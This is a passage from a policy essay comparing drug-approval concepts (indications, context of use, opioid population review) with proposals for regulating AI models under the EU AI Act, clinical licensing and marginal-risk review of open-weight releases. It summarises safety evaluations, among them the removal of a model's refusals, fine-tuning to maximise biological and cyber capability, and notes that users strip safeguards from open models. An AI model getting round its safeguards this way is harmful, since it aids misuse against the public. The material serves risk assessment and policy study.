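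Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this as the use the provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use", as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Like a drug's indication, the intended purpose determines what the assessment covers. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and test for accuracy. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment before sale, although for most Annex III uses it does this itself.

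The Act requires the provider to reduce the system's risks to a level acceptable for its intended purpose. It does not require the provider to show that the system has any benefit. The EU therefore judges risk in relation to a use but largely leaves buyers to judge the benefit, except where another law requires evidence of performance, as it does for medical devices.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The dates are fixed, and systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing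 updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

These duties apply to systems, so a file of weights does not count as high-risk by itself. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, mainly to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. The Act adds further duties for models that pose systemic risks.

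### When a general-purpose system acquires a high-risk purpose

A chat assistant sold for all kinds of work is a system, but its provider may not have named a particular use. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, if the provider presents the system as widely applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat its intended purpose as including those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the sales examples promote the excluded use. The guidelines will not be binding, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described them as a draft in November.

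The draft addresses the missing indication by making a provider that states no use responsible for every high-risk use it has not ruled out, as if the FDA presumed that an unlabelled drug was for every serious disease. Few providers could assess every high-risk use, so most would probably exclude such uses.

Responsibility then moves to whoever ignores the exclusion. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) goes further and argues that the user always defines the intended purpose of multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with a definition based on what the provider intends, or with the Commission's draft. On either reading, someone is responsible once a high-risk use is under way.

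It is harder to say when such a use has begun. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose project had input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among others, works through several cases. In the clearest case, a company builds a tool that sends job applicants' CVs to a general-purpose system and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the general-purpose system a recruitment purpose, even though it has made no technical changes to it.

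In another case, a company gives all its employees a general assistant. Some human resources staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills, but rank the candidates themselves. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. The same doubt arises when university teachers use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample solutions, then mark the papers by hand. CERRE warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. But a summary can influence who gets an interview almost as much as a ranking can, so a high threshold would leave some influential uses without review.

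Systems that plan and act on their own make the boundary even less clear. An assistant with access to a company's files and software might begin work that nobody assigned and that contributes to a high-risk purpose. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to this because the rule is written for cases in which a person or company changes the purpose.

Separate assessments can also miss risks that arise between applications. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery, a second uses the score to recommend doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The supplier of the first system releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. This shifts the scores, and the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Each system may have passed a sound assessment for its own purpose,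 but somebody would also have to assess the whole pathway.

### The FDA's practice with AI

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. FDA regulations define intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling, which officials can infer from advertising and other evidence. But a company is not taken to intend a new use merely because it knows that doctors use its product that way. The maker of a general chatbot may therefore have no device to submit for review, even if many people consult the chatbot about their health. The Commission's draft is stricter because it would hold providers responsible for foreseeable high-risk uses they had not excluded.

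*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow, well-defined tasks. Each tool has an intended use, so reviewers can assess it much as they do other devices.

The agency takes a similar approach to AI that companies use to produce evidence about drugs. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, under which a company must show that a model is credible for a particular "context of use". The context of use is the model's role and scope in answering a specific question.

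The guidance sets out seven steps. In one example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. Every participant in earlier trials stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose, and the sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who could go home. First, the sponsor states the question, which is who can safely skip the stay. Second, it defines the context of use, including whether doctors will rely on anything besides the model's output. Third, it assesses the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Both are high here, because the model's output alone determines who goes home, and a misclassified patient could have the reaction there.

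In the fourth step, the sponsor plans how to establish the model's credibility for this use, including the data and the performance measures. The sponsor then carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from it, and determines whether the model is adequate. If it is not, the sponsor can rely more on other evidence, collect more data, add safeguards or change the modelling approach. The sponsor can also revise the context of use, much as a drug company can narrow an indication. A model that is not good enough to decide which patients can go home might still be good enough to suggest which records a nurse should check first. In January 2026 the FDA and the EMA included a clear context of use among ten shared principles for AI in drug development.

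Generative AI, which produces new text or images, is harder to confine to one use. A chatbot that the FDA has cleared for one condition may still answer questions about another. Its manufacturer may have built it on another company's model and know little about how that company trained the model or when it will change. The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, spent its first meeting, in November 2024, on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

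A year later the committee discussed generative AI for mental health. FDA staff described a hypothetical chatbot therapist that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. They asked how the benefits, risks and safeguards would change if people could get it without a prescription, or if it treated children. The same model could run every version, but the committee would need different evidence for each.

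### Approval gates and files on components

Judging every application separately takes a lot of repeated work. If a thousand companies build on one model, each has to investigate it, usually without access to the training data. A fault in the model can also appear in all their products at once, which safety engineers call a common mode failure.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, proposed reviewing both the model and its applications. Stein and Dunlop interviewed 20 experts and based their scheme on the FDA's oversight of Class III medical devices, the highest-risk category. The developer of a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others build on) would need approval, with third-party audits, before putting it on the market. A company using the model in an application would need further approval in critical or high-risk areas.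 Existing sector regulators would approve the model for sets of use cases, according to the risk of those uses.

Stein and Dunlop accept only part of the case for judging applications. They want the model itself reviewed before release because they consider release the most obvious point at which risks can spread. They also acknowledge that the FDA assesses devices in narrow contexts, so its methods may miss systemic risks and unexpected capabilities. Reviewers of the model would still have no single endpoint for benefit.

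Drug master files let the FDA examine a component without giving a verdict on it. A company that makes an ingredient can send the agency a confidential file on its factory, processes and tests. The agency neither approves nor rejects the file. When a drug company applies to sell a product containing the ingredient, the file's owner authorises the FDA to consult it, and reviewers judge whether the information is adequate for that product. The ingredient maker can therefore keep its secrets from its customers and avoid resubmitting the same information for each drug. If it changes the file, it must notify the customers who rely on it.

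A model developer could file its training methods, test results and known weaknesses in the same way, and a company seeking approval for a medical chatbot could refer to that file. The amended Article 25 already contains something similar. When someone turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to do any of this, which may leave the new provider without the information it needs for its assessment.

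Article 25 also requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the information and help they will give. Open-source suppliers are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. A developer who publishes weights may never have dealt with the companies that use them, so it is hard to see how they would reach such an agreement. A public file could provide much of the same information, but it could not make anyone seek approval. Drug master files work because patients normally receive the ingredient only in a drug that the FDA has reviewed, whereas anyone can use published weights directly.

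### A licence for a role

Bressman and colleagues propose defining clinical AI by its role instead of its intended use, and licensing it roughly as governments license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A doctor's licence requires training and examinations and gives the authorities someone to discipline, without listing every disease the doctor may treat. According to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, the developer would obtain the licence for the base model, and the licensing authority would specify the model's scope of practice.

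Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes how a model could be licensed in stages. The model would first take the equivalent of national board examinations, then work under supervision in selected health systems, as a junior doctor does. The licence would state which functions it could perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those functions to allow, and could withdraw permission if the results fell below its thresholds. The developer would rerun updated tests every year and report on clinical performance. A board could suspend the licence or require changes to the model. Supervising clinicians and their institutions would be liable for the riskier functions, and developers for those the model performed with more autonomy.

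A role is broader than an indication but still gives reviewers something to judge. They could test a model on interpreting scans or answering patients' messages, and compare it with the clinicians who do that work now. Generalising from the tests is harder. An examination covers only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, and a licensing board trusts the result partly because it has long experience of how people with that training perform. For pembrolizumab, a shared biological fault gave the FDA grounds to generalise from a few cancers to many. Nobody has yet shown similar grounds for generalising from a model's examination score to cases it was not tested on, which is presumably why the proposal includes supervised practice and annual retesting.

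*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published with the proposal, calls the proposal "a clever thought experiment" and questions how easily anyone could define the responsible parties or find regulators with enough expertise. Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter later endorsed licensing in JAMA, particularly for clinical systems that set their own goals and carry out tasks without supervision. A bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off.

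The licence is least effective outside institutions. A hospital would have strong reasons not to use an unlicensed model, and a board that suspended a model's licence could stop the hospital from using it. But neither the hospital nor the board could stop a patient from asking the same model for a diagnosis at home.

### Models that never reach a regulated application

The main objection to judging only applications is that a downloaded model may never become an application that a regulator sees, so its uses would go unreviewed unless the release itself was judged. Fraudsters will not register an intended purpose, and neither will many harmless users. The AI Act's duties on users do not cover personal, non-professional activity.

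Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulators can still act where the harm would occur. A phishing email has to reach someone's inbox, where the same scanner can catch it whether its author used a private copy of a model or wrote it by hand. They also propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This would cover people who rent computing power from a company that runs the model for them. Stein and Dunlop would require hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to restrict or suspend models that prove harmful, though this would stop only new downloads from those sites.

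The reply is fairly strong for high-volume frauds that pass through email companies, banks or social networks, since those firms can build defences that work against any model. It is weaker where a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the hard parts of making a biological weapon are obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. Some of those steps do offer chances to intervene, but if a model made those steps much easier, the remaining defences would have to work almost every time. Narayanan and Kapoor also noted that developers had by then disclosed too little to show how well monitoring worked, even on closed models.

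They would also have testers look for new offensive abilities early, so that others could prepare. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a newsletter essay, puts the average lag between the best closed models and open ones at about three months. If testers found a dangerous ability only when a closed model came out, defenders might have about that long before anyone could run a comparable model privately. Email companies might be able to update their filters in that time, but hospitals and water utilities would struggle to replace vulnerable equipment.

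Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* instead proposes judging open-weight models in tiers before release, with stricter conditions for more capable ones. Regulators could combine this with separate reviews of applications. A hospital's diagnostic tool would still need evidence of benefit in its own setting. The developer of the underlying model would answer before release for dangers that no later reviewer could stop.

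## The view that a specified misuse can take the place of the indication

The developer of an open-weight model has to decide whether to publish it before anyone has built applications with it, so some researchers start from a harmful use instead of a beneficial one. They name a misuse, such as breaking into computer networks, describe who might attempt it and what those people can already do, and measure how much the release would help them. They call the added danger the marginal risk. A named misuse gives a reviewer much of what an indication does, including an outcome to measure, a population to measure it in and a comparator.

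### The marginal-risk framework

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this idea into a six-step procedure, adapted from how computer security specialists analyse threats. The group of 25 included Narayanan and staff of organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They defined marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. Each of the six steps has a rough counterpart in drug review.

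| Step | What the analyst sets out | Nearest part of drug review |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | The misuse, how it would work, who would attempt it and with what resources | The indication, meaning a disease and the patients who have it |
| Existing risk | How much of this harm people already face without open models | The row on the condition |
| Existing defences | Filters, laws and other protections already in place | The row on current treatment options |
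| Evidence of marginal risk | What open models add, given those defences | The difference between the treatment and control groups in a trial |
| Ease of defence | How far new or better protections could reduce the added risk | Risk management, such as warnings and monitoring |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | The column for evidence and uncertainties |

One of the two worked examples was sexual images of real people made without their consent. The makers are mostly individuals or online groups, and they target people they know or public figures. The risk existed long before open models. People had used Photoshop to make such images, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 with older techniques. The main defence was to remove the images from social networks. Open models added to the risk because people could retrain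 them to depict a particular person, and even non-experts could then use the retrained model. The developer of a closed model can enforce limits on such requests, but users of an open model can easily remove those limits.

New defences looked difficult because many of the models run on a laptop or a phone, so nobody could stop them from spreading. Authorities could still act against the images and against models tailored to produce them. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk here, citing several real incidents.

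Their other example, the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, produced the low risk estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor cited. The sixth step of the analysis lists the assumptions behind that estimate, which were that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anyone rereading the analysis after Mythos can therefore see which assumptions to check first.

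They also used the steps to grade seven earlier studies, each of a different misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They stressed that a gap meant only that the study could not show by itself that open models had increased the risk, not that the study was wrong.

A specified misuse is an imperfect substitute for an indication. The FDA does not need to study a drug's effect on diseases outside its indication, but a model's reviewer has to choose which misuses to study, and a reassuring result for one is little evidence about the rest. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework does not cover risks nobody has thought of. A drug's sponsor can also respond to bad results by narrowing the indication, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot prevent their use in cyberattacks. If the marginal risk of a single misuse is too high, the developer has to make the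 model safer or withhold it from everyone.

### A randomised trial with 153 novices

The closest thing to a clinical trial of misuse took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners do the kind of laboratory work involved in making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, with every language model blocked. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

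Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a set of goals, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The primary endpoint, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) reached it, as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

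So few people finished that the main comparison is not very informative. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore added a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models reducing success by about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

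How a regulator should act on such a result depends on who bears the burden of proof. In drug review, the sponsor does. This trial would give a regulator no grounds to block the model if the regulator first had to prove that it helped novices. The trial would also be insufficient for a developer who had to prove that the model did not double novices' success, because the interval extends well past two. Drug researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. They state beforehand how large a difference would be unacceptable and recruit enough patients to rule it out. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus yet on how much help to a novice would matter.

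The trial will also go out of date sooner than a drug trial. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and participants were held back partly because those models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials. They report that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. They also expect novices to get better at using models, and warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. A finding that models help little may not hold for more capable successors, although a finding that they help a lot probably would.

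Other features of the trial could mean that real misuse is harder than the results suggest. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and participants did the steps as separate tasks and did not have to combine them into one project.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Hong and colleagues tested only closed models. In August 2025 OpenAI had to judge an open one, gpt-oss, before publishing its weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's staff did this. They thought that testing only the version OpenAI planned to release would be misleading, since anyone who downloaded it could remove its refusals and train it further. They therefore altered copies to make them as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary who was technically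 skilled and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

They compared the altered copies with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology also with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was one point ahead. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but usually by a small margin. In cybersecurity it did no better than o3 on any test, and in exercises on simulated networks every model failed unless the testers gave it hints.

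OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" capability level, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open models, and that the marginal risk of publishing it was small. Their study was part of the reason OpenAI released gpt-oss.

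The endpoints here were test scores, which are surrogates for what an attacker could achieve. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that such scores can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in a laboratory, in which case OpenAI's tests erred towards overstating the risk. The tests could also have missed some of the model's capability, since Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and that better tools might have drawn out more.

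The comparisons were not like for like either. OpenAI did not alter the three rival open models in the same way as its own, so it probably overstated its model's lead over them. But in biology, it used a special version of o3 that refused nothing, to represent the most help a determined person could get by evading o3's safeguards. The public could not use that version, and people who failed to get round the safeguards had less help available than it provided, so gpt-oss would have added more for them.

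### The choice of comparator

A named misuse leaves the choice of comparator open, whereas a drug's indication largely determines it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises an earlier policy brief that suggested measuring marginal risk against either closed models or pre-existing technologies. Kapoor and colleagues start from the status quo but allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones. An analyst can compare a release against having no model at all, against earlier open models or against closed models, and that choice may determine whether the release looks dangerous or harmless.

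The control group in Hong and colleagues' study had no model. This comparison measures all the help that models add to what the internet provides, so it suits the question of whether the technology as a whole has made an attack easier. It is too harsh a test for a decision on one release, because the measured effect includes help that people can already get from older models.

Earlier open models are a better comparison for that decision, because people who want to misuse a model will have access to them whatever the developer decides. If a new model is barely more capable than those models, withholding it will prevent little harm.

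Closed models are the most contentious choice for the baseline. A closed model belongs in the baseline for an open release only to the extent that its safeguards fail and misusers can get similar help from it. Sometimes they can, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safer without checking how well their safeguards work. But most criminals had no access to Mythos while Anthropic restricted it to selected partners.

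How much the choice matters depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured this on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as having widened slightly since October 2025.

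The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the opposite trend in cybersecurity. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Both findings may be right, because the two organisations measured different things.

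The measured lag of open models varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and suggested that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. A reviewer concerned with one misuse would therefore do better to use a lag measured on that misuse than a general average.

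As long as open models trail closed ones, an open release will always seem to add no new capability when compared with the best closed model, however dangerous both models have become. A reviewer who used that comparison alone, and ignored the closed model's safeguards, would approve every open release until one outperformed the best closed model.

### How small steps add up

Comparing each release with the previous open model has a different flaw, because each release that passes becomes part of the baseline for the next. Let R₀ be the risk before any open models existed, and Rₙ the risk after release n. The marginal risk of release n is Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁. These differences sum to Rₙ − R₀, which can be large even if every difference is small.

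Suppose that 5 in 100 novices could complete some dangerous task using only the internet, and that each new open model multiplied that rate by 1.1. The first release would raise the rate to 5.5 in 100, a change that a trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would almost certainly miss. After ten releases, the rate would be about 13 in 100. A rule that allowed any release that raised the rate by less than 20 percent over the previous model would allow all ten. These numbers are invented, but Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of real open releases could bring open models to high or critical capability without any clear jump along the way. They therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

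A regulator could avoid this by using a fixed baseline, comparing every release with the internet alone and limiting the total risk. The decision with the most at stake would be about the first open model to exceed the limit, because refusing an equally capable one afterwards would prevent little. The regulator therefore also needs to compare each release with the latest open model, to see what withholding it would achieve. The fixed baseline would still show how much risk has built up and whether defences need strengthening.

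A developer in that position may say that a rival will soon publish something similar. If so, the marginal risk is the harm that people would do with the model in the meantime. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applies similar reasoning to closed models. He considers the debate about restricting Mythos moot because freely available models have closed the gap with the frontier. AISI's figures show that the gap has narrowed but is still several months, which defenders can use to repair their systems. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, and adds that open models are much cheaper to run.

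### The White House testing framework

In August 2026 the White House completed the testing framework that Trump's June order had called for. The framework is based on a single type of misuse. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* describes the tests, which developers may decline, as assessments of whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders know about it only from people who attended briefings.

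According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review before release, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model and log who used it. Open models are exempt, and the text includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*.

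A test for cyberattack capability specifies a misuse, but nobody outside the process knows which attackers the testers have in mind or what they compare the models with. The phrase "state-of-the-art" may also make the baseline shift over time. Read literally, it would cover a model only while few others could match it. A model with the same ability to attack computer networks would fall outside the framework a year later because other models had improved, even if the networks were no better defended.

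One argument for the exemption is that if open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, tests of closed models give the government early notice of what open ones will soon be able to do. Another is that a burden on American open models might push users towards Chinese ones, which the framework does not cover. On the day officials briefed the developers, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) noted that the exemption left it unclear how the administration would assess the security risks of the technology it was promoting.

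But early notice does not replace a test of the open model itself. The framework includes a review for closed models but not for open ones, even though mistakes can be corrected after release only in closed models.

The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to these models. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, relayed a WIRED report of 12 August that the White House planned to include them once they reached frontier-level capabilities. By November, officials do not appear to have announced that the change had taken effect. That month, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models had stopped publishing its research.

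Semafor contrasted the framework's secrecy with medicine, where governments do not approve drugs by secret methods. But its columnist thought there was little to hide, because the science of testing models is still immature and the scheme's practical value is that it gives the government a head start. Details of how a model attacks a network may well need to stay secret, but a general account of the threshold and the comparator would reveal much less. Without such an account, nobody can tell whether the framework would catch risk that builds up slowly.

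### Specified harms and general benefits

A drug trial usually measures benefits and harms against the same control group. A review based on misuse instead specifies an actor, an endpoint and a comparator for the harms, but lists the benefits only in general terms. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, credit open models with more innovation, faster science, greater transparency, more competition and a wider say in how models behave. They discuss the limits of each benefit, but do not assess any of them in steps like the six they use for risk. They acknowledge that their framework is not enough for a release decision, because it has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk and does not account for what would be lost by not releasing a model.

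This could bias a verdict in either direction, depending on how the reviewer treats unmeasured effects. A reviewer who counts only measured effects will put the benefits at zero and block a release over any proven harm, however slight. A reviewer who assumes that the benefits are large and demands proof of each harm will approve a release unless somebody has already done a convincing study of the relevant misuse. Few such studies exist. Kapoor and colleagues found most of the early studies incomplete, and the trial with 153 novices could not rule out either a useful amount of help or none. The second reviewer would therefore have approved almost any open release.

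Neither rule counts misuses or side effects that nobody listed. Hatheway (2026) made a related complaint in May in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. She wrote that federal testing concentrated on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and she wanted independent researchers to examine privacy and the reliability of information as well.

Whether an effect counts as a benefit or a risk can also depend on who is using the model. Hong and colleagues were studying misuse, so they treated success at growing cells as part of a dangerous skill. In a university teaching laboratory, the same improvement among the same undergraduates would be a benefit. In a misuse trial, that kind of help counts only as a harm, even though many more people may want to learn the technique for good reasons than for bad.

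Benefits also need to be measured against the same comparator as risks. A developer who says that a release will add little for criminals, because similar open models already exist, has to explain why it will add much for anyone else. There can be good explanations. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that Chinese open models are easier to hijack than American ones and are subject to Beijing's content rules. A safer American model of equal capability could therefore be worth having. But the paper also says that American releases must be capable enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, and more capable models would also help people who misuse them. It proposes that laboratories publish open versions on a schedule, each after passing independent risk evaluations, and acknowledges that the range of models both capable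 enough and safe enough may be narrow.

Those who begin with harms can reply that someone has to decide what to measure first, and that the gravest risks should come first. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise developers to list the uses, misuses and abuses they can reasonably foresee, and to identify which could have severe or catastrophic effects. Developers should then set limits on the risk they will tolerate and start measuring with the most significant risks. They should also document and track any important risk they cannot yet measure, which partly answers the worry about unmeasured harms.

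The reply justifies assessing harm before benefit. If the harm is large enough to outweigh any plausible benefit, the reviewer can stop there. Most results will be less decisive. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found a marginal risk that was small but probably not zero. They studied only the risk. To decide whether it was worth taking, OpenAI also needed at least a rough idea of what people would gain from gpt-oss over the open models they already had.

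## The view that all uses should be judged together, as with opioids and tobacco

Reviewers could also judge all the likely uses of a model together, good and bad. They would compare what happens if the developer releases the model with what happens if it doesn't, without first choosing a single use. Health regulators already work somewhat like this with opioids and tobacco, because a review limited to the intended customers would miss much of the harm.

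### Opioids and the people who are not patients

Under its general guidance on benefit-risk assessment, the FDA reviews controlled substances (drugs that federal law restricts because people abuse them) for the risks of misuse and accidental exposure as well as for their labelled use. It considers these risks for both the intended patients and "other populations who may have access to the drug". The agency cites the SUPPORT for Patients and Communities Act, a 2018 law in which Congress recognised that the FDA may consider misuse and abuse.

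In March 2016, the FDA asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how to include effects on society in its opioid reviews. The Academies' *Pain Management and the Opioid Epidemic* (2017) reported that annual overdose deaths from prescription opioids had tripled between 1999 and 2011. By 2015, 2 million Americans had a use disorder involving prescription opioids, and most heroin users said their problem had begun with these drugs. The vast majority of patients who receive opioids do not misuse them, but many lawfully dispensed pills reach people without a prescription, some through illegal markets.

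The committee thought the FDA's usual method of weighing one product at a time, using its manufacturer's data, worked well for most drugs. For opioids, it recommended asking whether the benefits clearly outweigh the harms given how people actually use the drug. Reviewers would consider pain relief and addiction among patients, as well as effects on their households and on crime and unemployment in their communities. They would also estimate how much of the drug would reach people without prescriptions, and whether it would lead some of them to use heroin. Clinical trials cannot measure most of these effects, so the committee wanted the FDA to use other sources too, such as online forums and reports from relatives.

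The FDA's draft guidance *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2019) describes how reviewers would do this. They first compare the drug's benefits and risks for patients who take it as labelled with those of other painkillers. They then consider its wider effects, including on children, teenagers and visitors in a patient's home. The colour or flavour of a tablet may make a child more likely to swallow it, and a used skin patch may still contain a lot of opioid. Reviewers also consider whether a tablet designed to prevent abuse might lead people to inject a drug they had been snorting. They compare these wider effects, like the effects on patients, with those of painkillers already available.

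Seven years later, the guidance was still a draft, and the FDA's May listing, *Opioid Analgesic Drugs* (2026), marked it as not for implementation. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Comments on the FDA's Draft Guidance for Industry*, called the 2019 text "woefully inadequate" because it focused on general factors and did not tell companies what specific evidence to collect. A review published by the FDA (2023) urged the agency to keep working on the National Academies' recommendations and to consider asking Congress for more authority over opioid approvals.

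To add up effects across a population, reviewers also need to know how those effects interact. Eggers, Krishnamurti and Fischhoff (2026), in *Applied behavioral and decision sciences in support of US FDA's drug regulatory mission*, describe SOURCE, a simulation the FDA developed in response to the National Academies. It follows Americans aged 12 and over as they start misusing opioids, develop an opioid use disorder, enter treatment and recover. Its builders calibrated it to 22 years of data. In one set of simulations, the largest and fastest reductions in overdose deaths came from helping people avoid fentanyl, a highly potent opioid, and from making the overdose antidote naloxone easier to get. Both policies slightly increased the number of people with an opioid use disorder, while helping people stay in recovery reduced both that number and deaths.

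A regulator using SOURCE therefore still has to decide how to weigh deaths against addiction. A regulator of open-weight models would face a similar choice with far less data, since even the oldest of these models have been available for only a few years. The FDA has also lost some of its capacity for this work. Eggers and colleagues report that the staff who helped its drug reviewers structure difficult decisions were no longer in service as of April 2025.

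### Opana ER

Opana ER is a slow-release form of the opioid oxymorphone. The FDA approved it in 2006 for moderate to severe pain that needed continuous, long-term treatment. In 2012 its maker, Endo, replaced the tablets with a version meant to be harder to crush for snorting or injecting. The new version met the standards for approval, but the FDA did not think Endo's data showed that it would meaningfully reduce abuse, and refused to let the label call it abuse-deterrent.

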